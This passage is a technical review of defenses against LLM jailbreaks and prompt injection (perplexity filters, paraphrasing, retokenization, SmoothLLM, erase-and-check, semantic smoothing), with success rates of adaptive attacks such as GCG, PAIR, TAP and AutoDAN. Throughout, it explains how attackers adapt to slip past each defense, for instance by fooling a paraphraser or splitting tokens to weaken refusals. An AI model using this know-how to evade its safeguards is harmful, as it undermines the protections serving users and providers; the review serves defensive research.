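| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With the filter in place, the best attack still succeeded almost every time. Two of the three attacks did worse when they adapted to it. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model gives the search a poorer signal, even if the model remains vulnerable. A real attacker could use whichever version works better, so the higher figure in each row is the relevant one.

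The result for Beam Search is more surprising, because the filter is supposed to detect random tokens. In an earlier static test on two versions of Gemini 1.5, with false positives again held to 1%, the filter had detected 75% and 69% of Beam Search's texts and none of those from TAP or Actor Critic. A 20-token window raised detection to 81% with no false positives and to about 90% with 1%.

The difference between the two measures may be part of the explanation. A detection rate covers all the texts an attack produced, but the success rates in the table are for the best one. If a filter catches 75% of texts and the attacker has ten to choose from, at least one will get through 94% of the time, assuming the filter's misses are independent. Dilution may also have helped, since the Beam Search example that Shi and colleagues print begins with a full paragraph of readable instructions.

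The user instruction classifier does much better because it doesn't depend on the wording of the attack. If the user asked for a meeting summary and the model is about to copy a passport number into a shared calendar event, the action is suspicious whether or not the injected text was fluent. The attacker also can't address the classifier directly, because the injected text isn't part of its input. The classifier is less useful when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, as when someone asks an assistant to forward work emails and the injection changes only the address. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions, so the table compares a classifier whose false positive rate is unknown with a filter whose rate they had fixed.

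Other checks that considered the model's response were less convincing. One classifier judged the response together with the retrieved text. On Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks succeeded against it at most 15% of the time, but a static Actor Critic attack succeeded 68% of the time. In the Gemini 1.5 tests, a version of it flagged 31% of harmless cases with one model and 82% with the other. Shi and colleagues blame the classifier's training on general safety violations and their use of spam emails as the harmless examples. A defense that checks the output doesn't depend on the attack containing gibberish, but it isn't necessarily accurate or robust.

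These results apply only partly to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has no trustworthy user request to compare with the model's action. An output check therefore has to determine whether the answer itself is harmful. Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that screens both prompts and answers, does this. Judging harm is harder than detecting odd text, but an attacker can't evade the check just by writing better English.

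### Fluency as a limit on attackers

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, put perplexity to a different use, comparing attacks. Such comparisons need a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do. Image researchers limit how much an attack may change the picture, but language-model researchers had no agreed equivalent, so the success rates reported for gibberish and fluent attacks might not be comparable. Boreiko and colleagues proposed requiring every attack to pass the same perplexity filter, and they recorded how much computation each one used.

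They didn't want the filter to depend on a particular language model, so they went back to counting. Their filter estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a),

where C(a, b) is the number of times token b follows token a in a large collection of text and C(a) is the number of times a occurs. They add one to each pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The counts come from about a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and forum posts. The filter slides an 8-token window along the prompt and rejects it if the perplexity in any window exceeds 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of real text. (Scores run far higher than with a language model because the filter knows only one preceding token.) Scoring a prompt requires only looking up counts in a table, and anyone can see which pairs of tokens made the score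 high.

They then restricted five known attacks to text that passed the filter and tried them on ten open models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful behaviors. Without this restriction, the filter cut the success rates of GCG and a random-search method, the two attacks that search for odd strings, to nearly zero. Once adapted, the random-search attack succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter, and GCG succeeded on 24%, compared with 28%. The three attacks designed to write fluent text succeeded on between 10% and 19% under the same restriction.

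The filter changed the attacks more than it weakened them. Against Llama-2-7B, about half of the token pairs in the original random-search suffixes never occurred in the trillion-token collection, compared with about 0.5% in the adapted suffixes. The original attack used unseen pairs because nothing penalized them, and it worked nearly as well on most models without them.

Boreiko and colleagues say that the low success rates in Jain and colleagues' adaptive test had created a false sense of security. To check this, they ran the random-search attack on Llama-2-7B with 50 requests, against both 2023 filters and their own. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time with any one of the three, each set to pass 99.9% of harmless prompts. For the plain filter, they reused the attacks built to beat the windowed one, and all of them passed the plain filter.

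The older filters did raise the attack's median computation about sevenfold, because the attacker had to run a language model to score every candidate. The counting filter raised it by about half. The sevenfold increase fell short of the large one Jain and colleagues had hoped for, and Boreiko and colleagues think it obscures the weakness without removing it.

The two tests' results differ partly because their filters were not equally strict. Jain and colleagues' filters flagged 6% to 9% of harmless prompts, while those in the later comparison flagged only 0.1%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their own threshold until it rejected 5% of ordinary text, the adapted attack had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. A strict enough filter can still limit this kind of search, but few providers would accept so many false positives, and a stricter threshold doesn't stop a jailbreak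 that a person has written in normal prose.

The filter also rejects far more requests in some languages than in others. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and found that, at its lenient threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean, but 26% in Spanish, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. They consider the rates relatively low for most languages with simple word forms, given that the collection was officially English only. Still, the German rate would be too high for anyone running a service in Germany. A provider would need separate counts, and probably separate thresholds, for each language it supports.

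Perplexity filters are nevertheless still used as one layer among several. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends them for production systems in its guardrails toolkit documentation. *Broken-Token (2025)* calls perplexity the classical approach to character-level filtering and proposes counting characters per token instead. Tokenizers store common words whole and break unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so a low count suggests disguised text, and computing it requires no language model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses (2026)* still lists perplexity filtering among proposed defenses, alongside paraphrasing, safety reminders in the system prompt and Llama Guard.

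## Paraphrasing and retokenization

Jain and colleagues also tested paraphrasing and retokenization, which alter every prompt before the model reads it. These defenses don't have to decide whether a prompt is an attack, as a filter does and sometimes gets wrong. GCG tunes its suffix token by token, so changing some of those tokens may stop the suffix from working, while an ordinary request should still work.

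### How paraphrasing works

In a paraphrasing defense, the system instructs a second language model, the paraphraser, to restate the user's prompt. The target model receives only the restatement and answers it as if the user had written it. If the prompt was a harmful request followed by 20 tokens of gibberish, the restatement will usually contain the request in new words and no gibberish.

The idea of paraphrasing prompts comes from image security, where researchers had a generative model encode and reconstruct a picture, hoping to keep the subject and remove the attacker's changes. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens. They sampled its output with some randomness, so the same prompt could be reworded differently each time.

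### Restoring the target model's refusals

The table shows how often Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca-7B complied in tests of paraphrasing. Alpaca-7B is an open model that follows instructions but refuses almost nothing.

| Target model | Request with suffix | Same prompt, paraphrased | Request without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

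On Vicuna, the suffix raised compliance by 74 points, and paraphrasing removed the whole increase. On Guanaco, paraphrasing removed 63 of the 65 points the suffix had added. On Alpaca, the suffix had added only one point, because the model already complied with nearly every harmful request. Paraphrasing turns an attack back into a plain request and relies on the target model's training to make it refuse, so it can't protect a model that would have answered the plain request.

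Alpaca's compliance fell seven points below its rate for plain requests. Jain and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5, the paraphraser, sometimes recognized a request as harmful and refused to paraphrase it. They see this as a possible second benefit, since an attack must also get past the paraphraser's safety training. But a paraphraser that refuses requests is acting as a content filter and can make the same mistakes as one. Shi and colleagues point out that a paraphraser with stricter rules than the target model can cause problems, presumably by refusing requests that the target model's developer wants answered.

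### The cost to ordinary users

Paraphrasing lowered AlpacaEval scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from GPT-3.5 occasionally answering an instruction instead of restating it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

A better paraphraser would probably make this mistake less often, but any rewording is harmful when the exact words matter. If a user asks for the grammatical errors in a paragraph, a paraphraser may correct them before the target model sees the text. A 100-token limit would also cut a long document down to a few sentences. Jain and colleagues suspected that quality would suffer more when a prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate.

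Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when they paraphrased emails before Gemini 1.5 summarized them. The summaries averaged a score of 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without it. Summarizing is an easy test, though, because a summary rewords the text anyway. The researchers expected a significant loss on complicated or detailed prompts and acknowledged that their data might not include such cases.

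Paraphrasing also delays the answer, because the target model can't start until the paraphraser has finished. A classifier can examine a prompt while the target model is working on it, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier flags the prompt. A smaller paraphraser would cost less to run, but Shi and colleagues warn that it might lose more of the prompt's details.

For these reasons, Jain and colleagues thought the most realistic option was to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector has flagged. If paraphrasing made answers 10% worse for the 6.3% of harmless instructions that their plain perplexity filter flagged, the average loss over all harmless instructions would be about 0.6%. But an attack that the detector misses would never reach the paraphraser, so this combination is no better than the filter alone against fluent attacks.

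### Getting an attack through the paraphraser

The paraphraser is itself a language model, so an attacker can try to control its output. Jain and colleagues described a two-stage adaptive attack. The attacker first finds a string that jailbreaks the target model, then searches for a prompt that makes the paraphraser output that string. When they tested the second stage with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, it reproduced all ten tokens of the chosen string.

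This was a single demonstration, and it required white-box access to the paraphraser. They expected the attack to be harder if the attacker knew neither the paraphraser nor its instructions. Still, paraphrasing did worse here than the perplexity filter, which the same search algorithm failed to beat even with full access.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested the complete two-stage attack on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or payment services. The prompt injections were hidden in the text that a tool returned, and the defense paraphrased this text before the agent read it. With no defense and no optimized string, the injections succeeded 56% of the time on an agent built on Vicuna and 9% of the time on one built on Llama 3.

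The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time on both agents despite the paraphrasing. They succeeded far more often against the Llama 3 agent with paraphrasing than unadapted attacks had against the same agent with no defense. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access and used each agent's own model as its paraphraser, so the attacker had only one model to study. A separate, secret paraphraser would probably have made the attack harder.

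### Two ways to split a word

Retokenization is a milder form of rewriting that keeps every character of the prompt and changes only how the text is divided into tokens. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A BPE tokenizer is built by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text into a new token. The tokenizer then applies these merges to new text in the same order, so most common words become single tokens.

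The merges for "studying" might first build "study" and "ing", then join them into one token. BPE-dropout skips some merges at random. If it skips the last one, the model receives "study" and "ing" as two tokens, although the spelling is unchanged. When only that merge remains, a dropout rate of 0.4 produces this split 40% of the time. A rate of 0 gives the normal tokens, and a rate of 1 splits everything into single characters or bytes.

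Jain and colleagues expected dropout to disrupt a GCG suffix because it would split some of the tokens in the particular combination the search had chosen. They expected ordinary requests to survive, since models learn from text full of misspellings and oddly divided words. However, the extra tokens take up more of the model's context window.

*Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) explains that BPE-dropout was originally used to train machine translation models, because training on several encodings of the same sentence makes a model depend less on any one encoding. Jain and colleagues instead applied it to the prompts of finished models. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) studied dropout during further training and found that moderate rates could help a model generalize, but that high rates produced fragments that conflicted with its original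 training.

### Weaker protection at a similar price

The researchers tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 and averaged four runs, because each run splits the text differently. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. They also tested Falcon-7B-Instruct, which has a different vocabulary. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Model | With suffix, normal tokens | With suffix, 0.4 dropout | Without suffix, normal tokens | Without suffix, 0.4 dropout |
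|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The Falcon results are weak evidence about the defense, because the suffix had made Falcon less compliant even without it. On Vicuna and Guanaco, about half of the attacks still worked. Vicuna complied with requests with the suffix at a rate 41 percentage points above its rate for plain ones, a gap that paraphrasing had eliminated. The suffixes evidently depended less on their exact tokens than the theory behind the defense implied.

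Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.41 to 47.64 and Guanaco's from 53.23 to 48.94, relative losses of about 12% and 8%. Retokenization therefore lowered the quality of ordinary answers about as much as paraphrasing did, and it gave much less protection. Higher dropout rates may also have made the defense look better than it was. In one example with a rate of 0.8, Vicuna output an apology and a statement that the request was unclear. A check for stock refusal phrases would presumably count this as a refusal, even though the model had only failed to understand the request.

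Jain and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, using a string of separate characters that dropout could not split. With dropout on, the attack succeeded no more often than plain requests on Vicuna and slightly less often than the original suffix on Guanaco. But they had optimized the string with dropout off, so the search could not adjust to the random splitting. A better test would have scored each candidate string under several random tokenizations.

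Later comparisons often use a weaker version of retokenization. *SafeDecoding* (2024) and *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) set the dropout rate at 0.2. Both attribute the choice to Jain and colleagues, who had found that 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. A poor result in such a comparison may therefore be partly due to the lower dropout rate.

### Why split words weaken refusals

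Retokenization nearly doubled Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests, from 6% to 11%. Its dropout algorithm applies to the request as well as the suffix, so it also splits the words that would normally lead the model to refuse. Jain and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens but were worse at refusing them when the tokens changed. Paraphrasing, by contrast, never turned a failed attack on Vicuna into a successful one.

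*Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) showed that this weakness was enough for an attack. It searched for ways of dividing a harmful request into tokens, without changing its text, that made a model answer it. The search was competitive with other leading attack methods, and adding it to an existing method could raise that method's success rate. A defense that retokenizes at random draws from the same set of divisions that the attack searches, though it usually won't pick the worst one.

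Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, investigated the cause in five families of open models. They made small changes to the spelling or spacing of harmful requests, which a person could still read but which broke words into unfamiliar tokens. They then measured the model's inclination to refuse at the first token of its answer:

Gap = max logit(r) − max logit(a).

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Here r ranges over openings typical of a refusal, such as "Sorry", and a ranges over openings typical of compliance, such as "Sure". If the gap is positive, the model favors a refusal.

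A search for harmful splits turned the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the requests that a model had been inclined to refuse, depending on the model. Even then, only 48% of the resulting answers were harmful. Because the search was designed to reduce the gap, these rates don't show how much damage random dropout does. A separate test of single-character changes is more informative. Every change altered the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap appreciably, and the sensitive positions were consistently in words that signaled the harmful topic. Random splitting therefore has little effect on a refusal unless it breaks one of those words.

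The likely explanation is a gap in the training data. Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public datasets used for safety training and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. The models they tested learned refusal behavior from private data, which might differ, but the finding is consistent with the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues speculated that training with BPE-dropout might teach models to refuse retokenized requests. Li and colleagues tried something similar by training models to refuse harmful prompts with altered characters. Direct training on refusals closed the gap in three of the five model families, but it also raised those models' refusal rates on harmless prompts by 19 to 61 percentage points. Training on pairs of better and worse answers did not reliably help. Li and colleagues tested only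 light fine-tuning, so a developer who included fragmented prompts throughout safety training might do better.

### Attacks carried by meaning

Both defenses are meant to preserve the meaning of the prompt so that harmless requests still work. This also preserves any attack that works through its meaning. If a user invents a story in which a character must explain something dangerous, a faithful paraphraser will retell the story and keep the request, and retokenization leaves the text unchanged. The designer could tell the paraphraser to drop background details, but honest users often include them because the answer depends on them.

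Rewording can even help the attacker, as it did against OpenAI's safeguard in *Do Anything Now*. A provider that paraphrased prompts before checking them against known jailbreaks could help the attacker in the same way. But paraphrasing sometimes helps against unusual wording. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it cut an attack's success rate on ChatGPT from 86% to 53%. The attack relied on obscure language, which paraphrasing made plainer.

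In Google's tests on Gemini, paraphrasing affected attacks that depend on odd tokens, such as Beam Search, differently from attacks that depend on persuasion, such as TAP and Actor Critic. Shi and colleagues paraphrased the retrieved text that contained the injected instructions. The table gives the success rates with paraphrasing. Without a defense, each attack succeeded at least 82% of the time on every model in the table.

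| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash, static | Gemini 1.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.0, static | Gemini 2.0, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 0% | 0.8% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor Critic | 1% | 0% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 40% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing worked best against Beam Search, as one would expect, since a paraphraser can remove random tokens without recognizing them. On Gemini 2.0, it reduced the attack's static success rate from 98.6% to 17.6%, while the perplexity filter had barely reduced it.

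The two attacks in ordinary language were harder to stop, especially on Gemini 2.0. Based on the early results, Shi and colleagues called paraphrasing effective on both versions of Gemini 1.5, but they advise testing defenses again on each new model. The newer model may not be the only reason for the worse results, because the attacker's instructions were in an email in the early tests and in a calendar event in the later ones.

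Prompt injection is also harder for paraphrasing to stop than a jailbreak. When a paraphraser removes the suffix from a request for a crime, the target model can recognize the crime and refuse. An instruction to put a passport number into a calendar event doesn't ask for forbidden content, and Shi and colleagues note that even a perfectly safe model might follow it because it looks legitimate. The model may have no trained refusal for the paraphraser to restore. Paraphrasing was also among the less effective of the eight defenses on the Vicuna agent when Zhan and colleagues tested plain-language injections, before they added any optimized strings.

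TAP's adaptive result is also evidence against the idea that a secret paraphraser would be hard to attack. Secrecy may stop an attacker who needs the paraphraser to reproduce an exact string, but TAP's instructions only have to remain persuasive after rewording. TAP works with black-box access, revising its text based on the model's outputs. It took 1,080 queries to Gemini 2.0 to find its best text against paraphrasing, and 4,320 to find its best text against the undefended model.

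## Random perturbation with voting or checking

A single random change to a prompt may miss the part that makes an attack work, and retokenization left about half of GCG's attacks intact. In autumn 2023, two groups proposed making many altered versions of each prompt and combining the results. SmoothLLM runs the target model on every version and takes a vote. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on every version and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Both had mathematical guarantees, unlike that year's perplexity filters and paraphrasers.

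### How SmoothLLM works

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing, an image-security method in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label is chosen. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite a continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether there is an adversarial suffix or where one would begin.

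The target model then answers every copy. A judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another model, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM treats these decisions as votes. If more than half of the answers are judged to be jailbreaks, it returns one of them at random. Otherwise, it returns one of the other answers at random.

The idea came from Robey and colleagues' observation that changing characters in a GCG suffix usually stopped the attack from working. According to the paper's text, changing 10% of the suffix by insertion or in a patch cut the success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2 to below 1%. The caption of the accompanying figure lists swaps instead.

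Another result suggests that a single altered copy isn't that safe. With two copies, an attack has to succeed on both to win the vote, so it should succeed less often than on one copy. Yet at q = 10%, two-copy SmoothLLM let through 13.9% of the attacks on Vicuna with swaps, 19.1% with insertions and 39.8% with patches. A patch can land entirely in the harmful request and leave the suffix intact, but that doesn't explain the result for swaps. According to the appendix, the figure comes from running SmoothLLM itself, so the rates below 1% may already include the benefit of voting.

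### What the vote adds

Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of disrupting the attack. Because ties go to the defense, it needs only half the copies, rounded up, and it holds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defense holds 99.4% of the time. If it needed six disrupted copies instead of five, it would hold 96.7% of the time. Either way, voting turns a fairly reliable disruption into a very reliable one.

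Voting has the opposite effect on an attack that usually survives the changes. A made-up story that leads up to a harmful request may still make sense with a few typos. If α is 0.1, one altered copy stops the attack 10% of the time, but a vote of ten stops it only 0.16% of the time, or 0.015% if six copies must fail. Adding more copies lowers these rates further.

SmoothLLM draws new random changes for every prompt, so an attacker can submit the same attack repeatedly. Even if the defense blocks 99.4% of attempts, the attack would get through at least once in 100 attempts about 45% of the time. The vote can't prevent this, but a provider could counter it by limiting repeated attempts.

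### What SmoothLLM's guarantee covers

Robey and colleagues derived α by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds if fewer do. The probability of changing k characters then depends only on the lengths of the prompt and suffix, the share q, and the set of characters from which SmoothLLM draws replacements.

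In one example, the average prompt has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, and there are 100 possible replacement characters. If SmoothLLM swaps 5% of the prompt's characters, it changes eight. When five changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack (k = 5), the probability α that a perturbed copy has at least that many is about 51%, and a vote over ten copies blocks the attack only 66% of the time. Swapping 10% raises α to 99%, and the vote then almost never fails.

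The calculation is correct if the assumption holds, but the defender doesn't know k for an attack nobody has seen. Robey and colleagues call the assumption simplifying and support it by pointing to the fragility of GCG's suffixes, but GCG wasn't designed to make them robust. The guarantee weakens if an attacker finds a suffix with a larger k, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks that aren't suffixes. The proof also assumes that the judge's decisions are correct.

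Security researchers usually call a defense certified when it has a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. SmoothLLM's proof covers only suffixes that are fragile in the assumed way, and whether a suffix is fragile depends on the attack.

### SmoothLLM's results and its inventors' adaptive test

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used swaps and more than six copies. By the paper's June 2024 revision, Robey and colleagues had also tested two newer attacks that add strings to a request, and SmoothLLM reduced the success rates of both to near zero. For their main comparison, they tried several values of N and q and reported the best combination, but a provider would have to choose these values before seeing the attack.

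SmoothLLM was designed to stop gibberish suffixes, but it also partly worked against PAIR, a harder attack in which one language model writes readable jailbreaks for another and revises them based on the other model's answers. With ten copies and q = 5%, SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

The researchers also looked for an adaptive attack. GCG needs a gradient, but SmoothLLM's random changes and majority vote aren't differentiable, so GCG can't optimize against it directly. They tried averaging the gradients over altered copies, but changing characters changes the number of tokens in a copy, so the gradients differed in size and couldn't be averaged. Instead, they optimized suffixes against a substitute that randomly changes tokens rather than characters, then used those suffixes against SmoothLLM with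 ten copies. The adapted suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

That is useful evidence about one way of adapting GCG, but the substitute altered only the suffix, while SmoothLLM alters characters throughout the prompt. Changing a character can also split a token into several pieces. Suffixes tuned to work despite one kind of change may not work under the other. The missing gradient also doesn't stop attacks such as PAIR, which need only the model's answers.

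### How erase-and-check works

If an attacker adds a string to a harmful request, deleting that string restores the request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built a defense on this fact in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. In the simplest version, which handles suffixes, a safety filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any of these as harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

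Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request P, and an attacker adds a suffix of 12 tokens. If d is 20, one of the versions has those 12 tokens removed, which leaves P. The filter flags it whatever suffix the attacker chose. If the filter recognizes P only some of the time, erase-and-check detects the attacked version at least as often.

Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate their certified detection rate without running any attacks. It equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. For one filter, they instructed Llama 2 to label each text as harmful or not. It detected 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. A small DistilBERT classifier, which they trained on other AdvBench requests, detected all 120 in its test set.

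Unlike SmoothLLM, which takes a vote, erase-and-check rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one shortened version. Kumar and colleagues also analyzed a version that required most of the shortened prompts to look harmful, and showed that it could certify only suffixes up to half of d in length. They could use the one-detection rule because users have no reason to disguise harmless prompts as harmful ones. However, the filter may misjudge one of the many fragments and cause a harmless prompt to be rejected.

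### Where that guarantee ends

Kumar and colleagues' theorem is much stronger than the SmoothLLM result because it doesn't assume that the attack is fragile. It covers any suffix of up to d tokens, including fluent ones that a perplexity filter would miss. But it doesn't cover longer suffixes, and it assumes that the attacker leaves the original request unchanged. An attacker who rewords, translates or encodes the request has written a different P, which the filter may not detect reliably.

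The certified rates are also specific to AdvBench, whose requests are short and blunt. The 100% rate comes from a classifier trained on the same collection. The theorem holds for any set of requests, but a filter that detects 60% of them has a certified rate of only 60%.

Erase-and-check can also handle a string in the middle of the prompt by removing each run of up to d consecutive tokens in turn. To handle tokens scattered throughout the prompt, it must try removing every combination of up to d tokens. For a 40-token prompt and d = 20, the suffix version makes 21 checks, the middle-string version 611, and the scattered version about 619 billion. Kumar and colleagues ran the scattered version with at most six erased tokens, and even the fast classifier took 28 seconds per prompt.

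More checks also mean more chances for a false positive. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless fragments, and its errors were independent, it would block 10% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 95% after 611. The real rates should be lower because the fragments overlap, but they still rise with the length of the prompt.

Some of these mistakes follow from the method itself. For example, "explain how to build a bomb shelter" is harmless, but when the defense removes the last word, the remaining request is harmful. If the filter flags the shorter request, the defense must block the longer one too. Training can't remove this conflict without weakening the guarantee.

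Kumar and colleagues had few false positives in their own tests. The suffix version with d = 20 accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, partly because they had trained it to accept fragments of harmless prompts. But the prompts, which ChatGPT had written, averaged only about 14 tokens. Erasing 20 tokens from a prompt that short leaves nothing, so many of the checks couldn't have produced a false positive. In the middle-string version with Llama 2, they could erase only 12 tokens before accuracy and speed got much worse.

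They also offered faster variants without the guarantee, including one that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. To test it, they adapted GCG to fool the DistilBERT filter, which then labeled every harmful prompt with a 20-token suffix as safe. The random variant detected over 90% of those attacks. If the filter had recognized only the exact original request, the variant would have caught about 30%, so the filter must also have flagged many prompts that still had part of the suffix. The attack was adapted to the filter but not to the erasing, so the test doesn't show how well the variant would resist an attack adapted to both.

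### What the copies cost

SmoothLLM with ten copies calls the target model ten times per prompt, plus whatever its judge requires. Using insertion perturbations on Vicuna, Robey and colleagues measured 4.2 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 3.5 seconds with two. Running the copies in parallel presumably kept the added delay small, but the provider still pays for the extra computation.

They argued that this compares well with the computation an attacker needs, since GCG uses about 256,000 model calls to make one suffix. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but with ten copies the attacker makes 25,600 times as many calls, which is between four and five orders. The comparison also leaves out that the defender must make the extra calls for every prompt, harmless or not, while an attacker can reuse a good suffix. A million harmless prompts would require nine million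 extra calls, enough to make about 35 GCG suffixes.

The changes also make answers to ordinary requests less accurate. On PIQA, a test of practical reasoning with two possible answers to each question, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without a defense. With 5% of the characters changed in patches, it scored 70.3% using 20 copies and 58.0% using two. With swaps and two copies, it scored 55.1%, barely better than guessing. Using fewer copies saves computation but lowers accuracy.

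Changing too many characters can distort the measured success rate. At q = 20%, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. This reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so the judge counted it as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues therefore recommend keeping q low enough that the prompt still makes sense.

They also proposed a variant meant to preserve quality, which counts a jailbreak only if every altered copy succeeds and otherwise returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt. They report no loss on harmless instructions and about the same protection as before. But as described, this rule would give an attacker the original jailbroken answer whenever even one altered copy failed to jailbreak the model. The reported protection suggests that the program they ran did not follow this rule.

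### Semantic smoothing

Random typos damage harmless prompts and often leave a persuasive argument intact. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept the vote but replaced the typos with changes meant to preserve meaning. The target model rewrites each copy of the prompt using one of seven operations, such as correcting its spelling, summarizing it or translating it into French. With ten copies, the defense needs ten rewrites, ten answers and a judgment on each answer.

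A small network chooses the operations for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG and PAIR attacks and on harmless instructions, rewarding it when the model refused the attacks and answered the instructions correctly. The network learned to favor summarizing and reformatting for attacks and lighter edits, such as correcting spelling, for harmless prompts. Summarizing can remove the fictional setting that makes a harmful request seem acceptable.

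The rewrites also suggest that some GCG suffixes carry meaning the model can read and don't depend only on an exact arrangement of characters. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the suffix or lost its purpose in only 17. In the others, it turned the gibberish into a recognizable instruction, such as asking for the answer as a poem or code. Human evaluators then saw one of the model's answers and two paraphrases, and 74% of the time they picked the paraphrase that matched the answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

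### Adaptive attacks on three smoothing defenses

Ji and colleagues tested their defense alongside SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. The static attacks were prompts made for the undefended model. For the adaptive tests, they ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against each defended model. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks written by people and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful ones. Zhu and colleagues have a different method with the same name.

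The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B for 50 AdvBench requests. The last column is the defended model's AlpacaEval score.

| Defense | GCG, static | AutoDAN, static | AutoDAN, adaptive | PAIR, adaptive | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 56% | 56% | 48% | 58.7% |
| SmoothLLM, insertions | 14% | 52% | 78% | 62% | 73.1% |
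| Erase-and-check | 0% | 2% | 60% | 28% | 62.8% |
| Semantic smoothing, chosen operations | 2% | 26% | 42% | 34% | 84.4% |

Both older defenses stopped GCG but failed against many of AutoDAN's prompts. SmoothLLM with insertions barely reduced the adaptive attack's success. Swaps worked better but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 28 points.

Erase-and-check is the clearest case of a static test overstating a defense's strength, since AutoDAN's success rate against it rose from 2% to 60% when the attack could adapt. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover prompts that surround the request with more text than the defense erases or that change the request itself. AutoDAN's prompts presumably do one or the other. The static detection rate was high because the filter could recognize those particular prompts, and nothing guaranteed that it would recognize new ones.

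Semantic smoothing had the best balance of safety and quality, although 42% of the adaptive AutoDAN attacks still succeeded. The voting may have contributed little. When the defense voted on paraphrases alone, adaptive PAIR succeeded 64% of the time and AutoDAN 66%. With a single paraphrase by a separate model, the rates were 70% and 60%, respectively. The two tests used different paraphrasers, but the results match the voting formula, which predicts little benefit from voting when attacks usually survive rewording.

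Each request accounts for two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. Robey was an author of both the SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing papers, so this was not an independent test of SmoothLLM. It was still harder than the original GCG test, and it made his earlier defense look considerably weaker.

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

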